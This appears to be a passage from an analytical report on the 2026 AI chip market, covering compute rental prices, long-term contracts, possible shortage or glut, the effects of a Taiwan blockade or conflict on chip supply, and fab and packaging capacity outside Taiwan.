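The composite hardly moved in early 2026, even as the shortage got much worse. Cloud companies usually set a fixed price for on-demand chips, which customers rent without a contract, and change it only occasionally. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April, but the shortage was not visible in posted prices alone. The one-year contract price is a better guide. SemiAnalysis estimates that price by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers. The firm also arranges some rentals itself, which gives it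 good access but also some financial interest in an active market.

Prices for later in 2026 come from other series, which differ widely. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In September, *AquiLLM* (2026) found list prices of $1.99–3.49 at the specialist provider RunPod and about $7 at Microsoft and Amazon. These figures cannot extend the one-year series in the table, but they suggest that the H100, a 2022 design, had not become cheap by the autumn of 2026.

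In mid-2025, many analysts expected H100 rents to fall steeply once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) arrived in volume. The midpoint of one-year rental prices fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, a drop of 44%. New hardware improved faster than that. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates that the price of a given amount of 16-bit arithmetic on new chips falls by 30% a year, or 59% over two and a half years. The midpoint then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, and some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

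An old chip is worth what its next-best substitute costs, so it loses value slowly when new chips are hard to get. If the server in the example above stayed useful for six years instead of five, the owner's cost per hour would fall from $3.21 to $2.85. A shortage can therefore lower the owner's hourly cost while raising the rental price.

### Rationing by contract

Sellers of wafers, memory and computing time choose their customers partly by how much those customers will commit, and for how long. If sellers instead let prices rise until demand matched supply, anyone willing to pay could get chips. TSMC has to choose among its wafer customers because it has promised stable prices, and at those prices they want more than it can make.

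Tenants who commit to longer contracts pay much less for compute. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly revenue from one megawatt of AI data centre under contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, recent three-year contracts at the cloud company IREN over $20 million, and five-year contracts at several companies $9.7–18.7 million. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 480 B300-class chips per megawatt, the short contracts work out to roughly $9.50 per chip per hour and the five-year ones to $2.30–4.45. The server in the example costs $2.57 per chip per hour if a tenant pays for every hour of the year. Five-year tenants therefore pay about 0.9 to 1.7 times that cost, while short-term tenants pay nearly four times.

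Cloud companies accept the lower price because a five-year contract makes it easier for them to borrow. This matters most to neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips and often build with debt. A lender will finance a data centre on good terms if a reliable tenant has already promised to pay for it until the loan is due. Sometimes a large cloud company signs the lease and passes the compute on to an AI laboratory, so the lender relies on the cloud company's credit. The smallest of these deals cover about 50 megawatts, or 24,000 chips. At Cape Fear Advisors' prices, a deal of that size commits the tenant to $2.4–4.7 billion over five years.

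Tenants also usually pay part of the price in advance. SemiAnalysis lists a typical prepayment of 25% for contracts of three months or more. By early 2026, some small laboratories had agreed to pay over 20% upfront even on deals of four years or longer, which had been unusual for deals of that length. Large laboratories were also renewing their leases on older H100s and H200s, so those chips did not return to the market. By March, customers had reserved all the capacity due to open before August or September.

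Tenants can commit in ways other than signing a long contract, and a very large tenant can get flexible terms. SpaceX, which runs Musk's Colossus data centres, expects $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic once it has delivered all the agreed capacity, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). After early 2027, the contract can end on 90 days' notice.

Customers offering to pay for SK Hynix's production lines, further up the supply chain, likewise expect priority in return. Very few companies can afford this.

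Cloud companies can also design their own chips. Google pays Broadcom for Broadcom's part in the TPU but avoids Nvidia's margin, which is much larger than the component cost in the example above. This makes Google's compute cheaper, but it doesn't add to the world's supply of HBM or packaging, and Nvidia can't use the memory stacks that go into TPUs. Outsiders may still benefit if the designer sells its chips. EconoTimes reports that Google began recording revenue from sales of complete TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, and that the investment bank Evercore expects such sales to outside customers to reach $75 billion in 2027.

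### Start-ups, universities and public machines

Start-ups feel a shortage early because they need small amounts at short notice and have little credit. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had none left. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, and customers were competing for B200s at Amazon at $14 an hour. A start-up that found 64 H100s at the March contract price would have owed $1.3 million for the year, about $330,000 of it in advance.

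This lasted for most of 2026. Rentals for terms under three years nearly stopped, because almost all new capacity went into five-year contracts with large laboratories and cloud companies that could raise money more easily, according to SemiAnalysis data in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Small tenants also paid more for the same hardware. Until November, SpaceX asked $15–15.50 an hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips, while its largest customers paid $10–12.

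Start-ups that only use models fared much better than those that run their own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's prices for model output fell by 49% from late August to late November while B200 rents rose by 48%. Companies that build apps on Claude therefore paid less for output, while those that rented chips to offer competing models paid more and could charge less.

The evidence on universities is thinner and consists mostly of individual projects. *DumpsterCluster* describes running a model with 70 billion parameters on discarded $60 graphics chips. *Puro-2B* (2026), from a self-described "poor lab", aimed to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using consumer graphics cards and a budget of $5,090. It estimates that Qwen2-1.5B took about $84,000 of compute at $3.25 per H100-hour. These projects show that researchers can do useful work without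 scarce chips, but not how many others gave up or which experiments nobody tried.

Public compute can fully replace commercial rental for a small project. Astronomers ran *AquiLLM* on one H100 through ACCESS, an American programme that gives researchers time on publicly funded machines. They paid nothing, and would have paid nothing even if market rents had risen. Training takes far more compute, even for models that are tiny by current standards. According to *Puro-2B*, Qwen2-1.5B needed about 26,000 H100-hours and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B needed 460,000. On a single H100, the first would take about three years and the second about 52.

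Some public machines are larger, but they are still small next to commercial ones. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips with the same logic die as the H100, and Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448. Together they amount to less than 0.2% of the 16 million H100e that may have been running worldwide at the end of 2025. JUPITER could in principle supply the 460,000 GPU-hours used to train Llama-3.2-3B in less than a day, but many research groups share it and each gets a small part. Public schemes therefore seem to provide enough compute for researchers who study or adapt existing models, but far too little for anyone who wants to train a large one.

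A long shortage would eventually affect publicly funded computers too. Governments usually budget a set amount of money, so if servers cost 18% more, as in the example where Nvidia keeps its markup, the same budget buys 15% fewer.

### If spending falls and leaves a glut

By late November 2026, investors had worried for months about a glut of chips rather than a shortage, though there was little evidence of a glut. Parekh reports that on one day that month, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 6% and those of two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell by 11%. CoreWeave's bond buyers also wanted high returns, which Rike and Buchanan attribute to a sharp rise in the risk those buyers saw in AI.

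Chip rents had begun to fall. They are better evidence of whether chips are standing idle than share prices, which reflect expected profits. SemiAnalysis recorded a 10% drop in B300 contract prices in November, the first monthly fall for most types of contract. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters to $10–12, and Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

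It is too early to call this a glut. B200 rents on Ornn's index were about 9% below their early-November peak, according to Parekh, but 中财网 reports that they were still 40% higher than three months before. New supply also explains much of the fall. Nvidia and its partners were bringing over 600 megawatts to market, mostly on contracts of one to three years, SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts, and about 300 megawatts needed different tenants because of new American export rules. Musk said that rents were falling only for clusters of up to about 5,000 chips without very fast networks, and still rising for large, tightly connected ones. He has an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents out compute, but the company was also trying to rent GB300s (B300s in Nvidia's rack system) for its own use, and would only consider chips that were already running.

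A glut would require demand to fall while deliveries kept growing. Continued growth in deliveries is plausible, since JPMorgan forecast in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. However, chips without a powered data centre would sit in warehouses and do little to lower the price of renting compute.

If the chips were running, rents could fall far. An owner who has already bought the server in the example spends only about 60 cents per rented hour on electricity and maintenance, so renting it out at any higher price is better than switching it off. But nobody would build a new one to rent out for less than $3.21 an hour, or $3.79 with a 15% loan, so at rents between 60 cents and about $3, existing servers would stay in use while new construction stopped.

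The main winners from cheaper compute would be buyers the shortage had shut out: start-ups that need chips for a year, universities with money to spend, and companies running freely downloadable models. Small clusters would probably get cheap first, which would help with inference and modest experiments more than with training a large model. This had started to happen by December, when a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and bargain over the price. Laboratories with five-year contracts would keep paying the old rate and could recover only part of it by subletting.

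Lenders and neoclouds would lose the most from a glut, which could also lead to the next shortage. When rents fall, planned data centres can no longer get long contracts, and without those they can't get cheap loans. Nvidia has tried to keep sales going by promising up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers, according to 中财网. But these guarantees would come due when customers were failing to pay, which is also when Nvidia's own sales would be falling. Cancelled data centres would mean cancelled chip orders, and memory makers, wary after their losses in 2023, would be quick to postpone new fabs. Fabs take years to build, so cancelling one in 2027 would reduce output around 2030 or later, when demand might well have recovered.

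## What would happen to AI compute if Taiwan stopped shipping chips?

TSMC makes and packages most of the world's AI chips in Taiwan, so a halt in shipments would cut off most of the supply of new ones. The damage would depend mainly on how long the halt lasted, which would depend on its cause.

### From customs inspections to destroyed fabs

China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. In a study carried by Insurance Journal (2026), Bloomberg Economics models five scenarios for the island. It considers both a war and a full blockade unlikely for now, and a further rise in tension without a major crisis most likely. The durations in the table below are rough because nobody can forecast how long a conflict would last.

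| Event | What stops | Possible length | What recovery needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs quarantine | Some ships and flights | Weeks | Airlines, shippers and insurers willing to return |
| Blockade | All exports, then production as fuel runs out | Weeks to months, plus the restart | Fuel, steady power, chemicals and gases, recalibrated machines |
| Invasion, fabs intact but idle | All exports and production | Months of fighting, possibly years afterwards | The same, plus local staff, foreign engineers and spare parts |
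| Invasion, fabs destroyed | All production at those sites | Three to five years or more | New buildings and machines, and people who can run them |

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would inspect traffic and stop selected ships, citing customs law. China might also require aircraft to declare their cargo or land on the mainland first. The restrictions on aircraft would matter more for finished AI chips, which are light and valuable enough to travel by air. The research firm Rhodium Group and the German Marshall Fund describe a quarantine of Taiwan's main ports that lasts several weeks. In their scenario, American warships escort merchant ships through, and then both sides back down. TSMC could keep making wafers in the meantime and ship the backlog later, so most buyers would still get their chips, but late. China could do more harm by letting ordinary cargo pass and turning back only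 the AI chips bound for the United States.

A blockade would also cut off fuel imports. Taiwan imports 97% of its energy, and in February 2026 it had enough natural gas in stock for 11 days, according to official figures reported by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. Gas provides 50.6% of the island's electricity and coal 31.2%. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 26 war games of a blockade for *Lights Out?*. In most cases gas ran out within 10 days, while oil and coal would last seven to 20 weeks without resupply, Taiwan News reports. Defense News (2025) quotes CSIS's estimate that electricity production might fall to 20% of its normal level, a level at which all manufacturing stops. SETN's figures make this plausible, because only 18% of generation would remain without gas and coal.

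If Taiwan's energy imports were cut off, its fabs might have to stop well before its coal ran out. Fox News describes a report by Singleton and Montgomery in which such a cutoff halves Taiwan's power generation within weeks, and the government has to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers. According to Taiwan News, an American airlift would need more than 800 planes a day and would still provide only bare necessities.

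Bloomberg Economics expects that exports could take months to resume after a blockade if the fabs had stood idle. Engineers would need steady power to restart the machines, and would then have to clean, recalibrate and test them. A new wafer also takes two to three months to move through a leading-edge fab before packaging begins. A ten-week blockade that shut the fabs could therefore interrupt shipments for about half a year.

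An invasion could leave fabs idle even if no missile hit them. Bloomberg Economics expects cyberattacks or severed cables to cut off the fabs' utilities, and thinks engineers may be reluctant to work during a siege. Recovery would depend on who controlled the island. Rhodium Group and the German Marshall Fund describe a failed invasion in which Chinese forces withdraw from the main island after several months and Taiwan suffers about 100,000 military and civilian casualties. ASML and the other toolmakers could then send their engineers and spare parts back.

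If China controlled Taiwan, it would probably get far less out of the fabs than TSMC does. According to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace (IEP), sanctions and an exodus of skilled staff would make even undamaged fabs hard to operate. EUV machines also need regular servicing that only ASML can provide. For American chip designers, intact fabs under Chinese control might be no more useful than destroyed ones, since Beijing would decide who got their chips.

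Destroyed fabs would take longest to replace. A single new fab takes three to five years to reach full production, and replacing many at once would be slower because ASML can make only a limited number of EUV machines a year. The IEP thinks the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Japan could eventually emerge stronger. Their share of chip production could plausibly grow, but total production would be much smaller for years.

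### How far compute would fall behind

Suppose that the installed stock of AI compute would have grown by a factor *g* each year, from *S* today to *Sg*^*t* after *t* years. The new chips would have added *S*(*g*^*t* − 1). If only a share *f* of production survives, the stock grows by *f* times that amount instead. As a fraction of the stock that would otherwise have existed, the shortfall is

shortfall = (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*^(−*t*)).

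A reasonable value for *g* is 2.3. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) projected that American designers would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 26 million H100e by the bit-width method. Designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so adding a year's output at that rate would bring the total to about 46 million, or 2.3 times as much. The two figures use slightly different counting methods, so the result is approximate.

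| Time since shipments stopped | Shortfall if no production survives (*f* = 0) | Shortfall if a tenth survives (*f* = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 19% | 17% |
| Six months | 34% | 31% |
| One year | 57% | 51% |
| Two years | 81% | 73% |

Total compute would still grow despite a 73% shortfall. Without the disruption, the stock would have risen from 20 million H100e to 106 million after two years. With a tenth of production surviving, it would reach about 29 million, which is still 43% more than at the start. The surviving fraction, *f*, depends on fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan, and it would probably be lower in a war than in a blockade. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would also disrupt ports in Japan and South Korea, which would delay HBM shipments.

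A stoppage causes a larger shortfall when the compute stock is growing faster, and the growth rate matters as much as *f*. If the stock would have tripled, as it did in 2025, losing all production for a year would leave it 67% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If AI spending had already slumped and the stock would have grown by only half, the shortfall would be 33%.

The formula leaves out three things that could matter a good deal:

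- **Inventories.** Chips already sold but not yet running would soften the first few months. If installation takes three months, about 4 million H100e were in this position at the end of 2025, enough to raise the running stock by a quarter.
- **Retirement.** Old chips fail or become too costly to run, and without new ones the stock would slowly shrink. Owners would probably respond by keeping old machines longer.
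- **Emergency reallocation.** Samsung and Intel could give AI chips some of the wafers they now use for phones and PCs, which would raise *f*. But few designers could switch foundry quickly.

The formula also assumes that the stoppage continues. If shipments stopped for six months and then returned to the level originally planned for that date, about 10 million H100e would be permanently missing. That is 22% of the planned stock one year after the stoppage began, but only 10% after two years, because the planned stock would keep growing. But the crisis might also delay every new fab and production line by six months, which would keep compute half a year behind schedule, or 34% below plan, for as long as the growth continued. The second outcome seems closer to what would happen in a serious blockade, since TSMC could hardly expand its fabs without power to run them.

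Companies that already held chips would gain a great deal relative to those that did not. Suppose a laboratory has 1 million H100e, and a newcomer has 200,000 and another 800,000 due within a year. If the laboratory bought nothing more, the delivery would make them equal. If shipments stopped before the order arrived, the laboratory would keep its fivefold lead. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would keep roughly their present share, and anyone who wanted more compute would have to rent it from them or from another owner.

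The price of renting AI compute would probably rise steeply, as it did in early 2026 even though chip output was still growing. Customers with long contracts would be protected until those contracts ended, but a customer whose provider could cancel at 90 days' notice might soon face a much higher price or lose the machines. Universities and start-ups that rent by the month would have the least protection. Even the customers that fared best would be worse off than they had planned, because they could not expand either.

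### What the estimates of economic loss measure

Estimates of the damage to the world economy range from about $2 trillion to over $10 trillion. Much of the difference arises because the estimates cover different events and use different methods. The lowest comes from Rhodium Group's 2022 analysis, *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*.

| Source | Event | Estimate | What it measures |
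|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Well over $2 trillion a year | Economic activity at risk |
| IEP | Blockade | $2.7 trillion; world output down 2.8% | Lost output, first year |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | World GDP down 5.3%, or about $5.9 trillion | Lost output, first year |
| IEP | Full-scale conflict | $10 trillion | Loss to the world economy |
| Bloomberg Economics | War between the US and China | $10.6 trillion; world GDP down 9.6% | Lost output, first year |

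Rhodium Group's total consists mostly of $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue that makers of electronics, cars and computers might lose. For this figure, Rhodium Group assumes that each industry's revenue at risk is proportional to its share of chips from TSMC. The rest is $565 billion of other trade with Taiwan and $270 billion of China's trade that would lose its bank financing. Revenue includes the cost of inputs, so it overstates the loss in GDP. But the total also leaves out sanctions, military escalation and all knock-on effects, and Rhodium Group calls it a floor for the activity at risk.

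The two blockade estimates that measure output differ by a factor of about two. The IEP expects Taiwan's economy to shrink by nearly 40%, compared with 12.5% in Bloomberg Economics' model, even though the IEP's total is the lower one. Their figures for China are fairly close, at 7% and 8.9%. The gap must therefore come mainly from other countries. The IEP attributes $1.6 trillion of its total to China and Taiwan, which leaves $1.1 trillion for all other countries. Bloomberg Economics expects American GDP alone to fall by 3.2%, or about $1 trillion.

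Bloomberg Economics estimates such large losses abroad because it assumes that a product can't ship if one of its chips is missing. A blockade then cuts output of advanced electronics by 60% and output of cars and home electronics by 30%, in line with the fall in chip supply. In a war, China also withholds its own older chips and trade between the US and China stops. Output outside China then falls by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for cars and home electronics. Stockpiles would reduce these losses, as would saving scarce chips for the most valuable products. In the extreme case where every industry that needs chips shuts down, the loss from a war exceeds 15% of world GDP.

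Bloomberg Economics assumes a full year of disruption in both of its scenarios, mainly to make them comparable. It expects a war to last a few months and a blockade to end much sooner than a year, so its headline numbers are probably too high for the conflicts it considers plausible. But it also warns that a crash in AI investment could make the outcome worse than its model implies.

Financial markets could hurt AI compute even if every chip left Taiwan on time. CSIS's *Scared Strait* argues that markets would react first, and that losses in the real economy would match financial losses only in something like a blockade or combat. A neocloud that had to refinance during a panic would be hurt quickly, because its costs depend heavily on interest rates.

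None of these estimates is specific to AI. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity at 62%, while Rhodium Group used 92%, based on older data and a different definition. Dependence on Taiwan for AI accelerators is closer to the higher figure, so AI compute would lose a larger share of its new supply than most other products.

### Does dependence on Taiwan deter an attack?

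The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it. Attacking Taiwan would badly hurt China itself. Bloomberg Economics expects Chinese GDP to fall by 8.9% in a blockade and 11% in a war, and the IEP reports that China receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports. An earlier version of the Bloomberg study, carried by The Columbian, argued that the $10 trillion cost of a crisis gave all sides a strong incentive to avoid one.

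*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that AI is weakening this protection. American export controls have cut China off from Taiwan's best AI chips, while American laboratories depend on them. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they would have an incentive to stop the supply, because doing so would harm the United States more than China. That incentive would weaken over time, because TSMC's American fabs will make the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

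Stratechery, a technology newsletter, uses similar reasoning to argue that China should depend on both American chips and TSMC. It argues that Chinese missiles could destroy TSMC's fabs without an invasion, and that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to take TSMC "off of the board". IFP instead wants the largest possible American compute advantage, and its analysis focuses on how exports would shrink that advantage.

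Destroying Taiwan's fabs would stop the American lead from growing but would not remove the chips already in American data centres, which weakens the argument that AI turns the fabs from a shield into a target. At its expected 2026 output of less than 1 million H100e, Huawei would need more than 14 years to produce the roughly 14 million that the five largest American owners already had at the end of 2025. An attack would help China catch up only if China could then expand its own production very quickly, during a war and under sanctions.

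The older argument for the shield also still has force. The export controls cover AI chips, but China's factories still need Taiwanese chips for phones, computers and cars, and these account for most of the estimated economic loss. However, there is now something to weigh against that loss.

Neither chips nor AI alone is likely to decide whether China attacks Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say Taiwan's status is fundamentally a political question for Beijing, and that Chinese leaders may think American hopes for AI are overblown. Rhodium Group notes that Xi Jinping might act despite expecting heavy losses, for example if he thought Taiwan was about to separate permanently. Dependence on Taiwan's fabs probably discourages an attack that China doesn't see as necessary, but it is a much weaker deterrent in a crisis where Chinese leaders believe they would lose Taiwan by waiting.

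### Earthquakes, gas and helium

Taiwan's fabs have handled earthquakes much better than they could handle a blockade. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC reported that more than 70% of its tools were running again within ten hours and all of them within three days. It estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion (about $90 million). A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion. By the formula above, three days without any production would leave the stock of AI compute only about 0.7% short. A quake that cut power for weeks or damaged many EUV machines would be far more serious, but we can't infer much about how likely that is from these two examples.

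The war with Iran in 2026 was a longer test. Iranian strikes hit Qatar's Ras Laffan industrial complex on 28 February, and QatarEnergy soon stopped production there. This took roughly 30% of the world's helium off the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. Chipmakers use helium for cooling during production. Neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

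Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Fitch estimated that South Korea bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar (Fortune, 2026). Other exporters then made the shortage worse. Russia restricted helium exports in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China imposed a temporary ban on 10 July. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interpreted the Chinese ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption.

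The large chipmakers seem to have avoided serious trouble from the helium shortage, although Tom's Hardware had warned that fabs were weeks away from feeling it. Ten weeks in, TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* found little effect on them. In November, with Qatar's supply still cut off, a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plants shutting down. SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that there was "almost no chance" of an effect on its business. Companies have reasons to reassure their customers, but TSMC also raised its sales forecast in October, which makes a hidden helium crisis hard to believe. Smaller companies were more vulnerable. One of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, restricted its allocations.

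Recycling and a change of suppliers explain much of this. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights, and keeps large inventories. It therefore has to replace only 10–20% of its use, so a stock that would last one month without recycling lasts five to ten. That gave buyers time to find other sources. By July, the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in Wang (2026), *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*.

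The war also interrupted Taiwan's gas imports from Qatar. In June, Taiwan's state energy company, CPC, hoped shipments could resume in early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that an energy cutoff in Taiwan could devastate the world economy, but the economy ministry rejected his concerns (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*). When the conflict spread to the Red Sea in July, the ministry brought forward its winter fuel planning, although supplies were still stable (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*).

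So far the gas shock has mostly raised costs. *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher* (Liu, 2026) reports that the state power company paid more for fuel, and that in September the government kept electricity prices unchanged until the end of the year while it sought NT$71.1 billion (about $2.2 billion) in public money. Fabs therefore avoided an immediate rise in their electricity bills. Taiwan got through the loss of Qatari gas and helium because ships from other countries could still reach its ports. A blockade would stop those ships, and 11 days of gas would leave very little time to find another solution.

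## How far can factories outside Taiwan protect supply?

A fab outside Taiwan protects the supply of AI compute only if other plants outside Taiwan can turn its wafers into working chips. If the world kept 20% of its logic wafer production but none of its advanced packaging, it could make no AI chips, and losing Taiwan's factories in late 2026 would have left it close to that position.

### Plants that run and plants that companies have announced

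| Leading-edge logic plant | Process | Status in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | 2 nm or finer | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No date |
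| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3 nm | Under construction | 2028 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2–4 nm | Running | Already under way |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Trial runs due in December | 2027 |
| Intel Arizona | 18A, roughly a 2 nm process | Running | Since late 2025 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2 nm | Making prototypes | 2027 |
| Intel Ohio | Undecided | Under construction | 2030 or 2031 |

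TSMC's site in Phoenix matters most, because it already makes logic dies for Nvidia. Its first fab has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. TSMC describes the planned output of the whole campus only as tens of thousands of wafers a month. The encyclopedia article *TSMC Arizona* reports that the first fab started at 10,000 wafers a month, with a plan to reach 30,000.

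AI chips get only part of TSMC's Arizona output. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the first fab there in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If those chips average 60–100 mm², Apple needs roughly 8,000–15,000 wafers a month, or between a quarter and a half of the output of a fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month. AMD also plans to make server processors in Phoenix.

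Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, is the next large addition. Wang (2026), in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*, expects trial runs to start in the second half of that month. Customers have reportedly booked all of the plant's capacity (Wang, 2026, *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins*). But much of it will go to Tesla, which has a $16.5 billion agreement for its AI6 chip, according to the Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026). Tesla wants such chips for cars and robots as well as data centres. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that whether Samsung also wins orders from Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, depends on yields at Taylor.

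Intel makes its own processors in Arizona but has struggled to find large outside customers. Rapidus, which the Japanese government backs heavily, made its first 2 nm transistors in 2025 but has never run a fab at full volume. Europe has one plant near the leading edge, Intel's in Ireland. Intel cancelled a much larger one in Germany in 2025. The fab that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make 12–28 nm chips, mostly for cars and industry.

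Some of these projects have kept to schedule and others have slipped by years. When the US government made its award to TSMC in 2024, NIST, which runs the programme, listed the first half of 2025 for the first Arizona fab and 2028 for the second. TSMC beat the first date and now expects to beat the second, though the second fab is about a year behind TSMC's own 2022 plan. The longer delays are at Samsung's Taylor site, which was originally due to open in 2024, and Intel's Ohio site, which was due to open in 2025.

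Weak customer demand seems to explain the long delays better than construction problems do. C.C. Wei said TSMC brought the second Arizona fab forward because American customers urged it to (Focus Taiwan, 2026). By contrast, TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites* links trouble at the Japanese and German projects partly to weak demand from carmakers. Long delays are therefore unlikely while AI companies want every wafer they can get, but much more likely if AI spending falls.

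TSMC is also still expanding faster in Taiwan. It plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six overseas, according to 张. It is considering a site in Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory Musk plans to build, on the condition that TSMC runs the plant. About 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and finer will be in Arizona once it finishes every fab it has announced there, but it has given no date for this.

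HBM depends on Taiwan much less than logic does. SK Hynix and Samsung, which together have 83% of the market, make theirs in South Korea, and Micron makes its HBM in Japan and Taiwan. The weak point is the base die beneath each stack, which for HBM4 SK Hynix buys from TSMC and Samsung makes itself. Without Taiwan, the supply of HBM4 might fall to little more than Samsung's third of the market until SK Hynix found another foundry. SK Hynix could keep making the older HBM3E, whose base dies it produces itself. The United States makes no HBM yet, but SK Hynix plans to open an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in 2028.

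### Arizona's AI chips still go to Taiwan for packaging

In July 2026, TSMC finished some of the first GB300 dies in Arizona and then flew them to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, according to Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. Foxconn and Wistron have set up assembly lines in Texas that can build the finished chips into servers. Even when an AI server's dies are made in Arizona and the server is assembled in Texas, its chips may therefore still cross the Pacific twice for packaging. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, also identifies packaging as the main gap.

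A blockade of Taiwan would leave these dies stranded in Arizona. TSMC could store them for a long time, so it could keep making them and package the backlog later, but nobody could use them until then. Some Nvidia chips are an exception, such as the RTX Pro 6000, which uses ordinary graphics memory and doesn't need CoWoS, as I-Connect007 points out. Such chips can run many AI models but are much less suitable for training large ones.

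Several companies are now trying to close the gap:

- **Amkor**, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona that I-Connect007 expected to open in 2027 or 2028. In September 2026, Amkor announced a second phase that would nearly triple the floor space, from 33,000 to 93,000 square metres. It expects to start building in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029.
- **TSMC** began early construction of its own first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026 and plans a second. It has also signed a 10-year agreement with Amkor, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026).
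- **Nvidia** is paying Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand in Arizona (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*).
- **Intel** has packaging lines in New Mexico and Malaysia. Its technology differs from CoWoS, so a designer usually has to adapt a chip before Intel can package it.

Nvidia's prepayment is probably the best evidence that the Amkor plant will matter for AI chips, since Nvidia would be unlikely to spend $1.5 billion on lines that couldn't package its products. But neither Amkor nor TSMC has announced how many chips its Arizona lines will package.

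### How much output would survive the loss of Taiwan?

A rough estimate is still possible with assumptions about the missing numbers. The later figures are guesses and could easily be wrong by half.

- **Planned world output.** AI chips use 100,000 packaging wafers a month in late 2026, 200,000 in 2028 and 300,000 in 2030. The first figure is the middle of Epoch AI's range for TSMC. The others assume that growth slows sharply, since TSMC planned to expand CoWoS by over 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to 赵颖 (2026), in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*.
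- **Logic needed.** The B300 figures used earlier give 18 chips per logic wafer and 14.4 per packaging wafer, so each packaging wafer needs 0.8 logic wafers.
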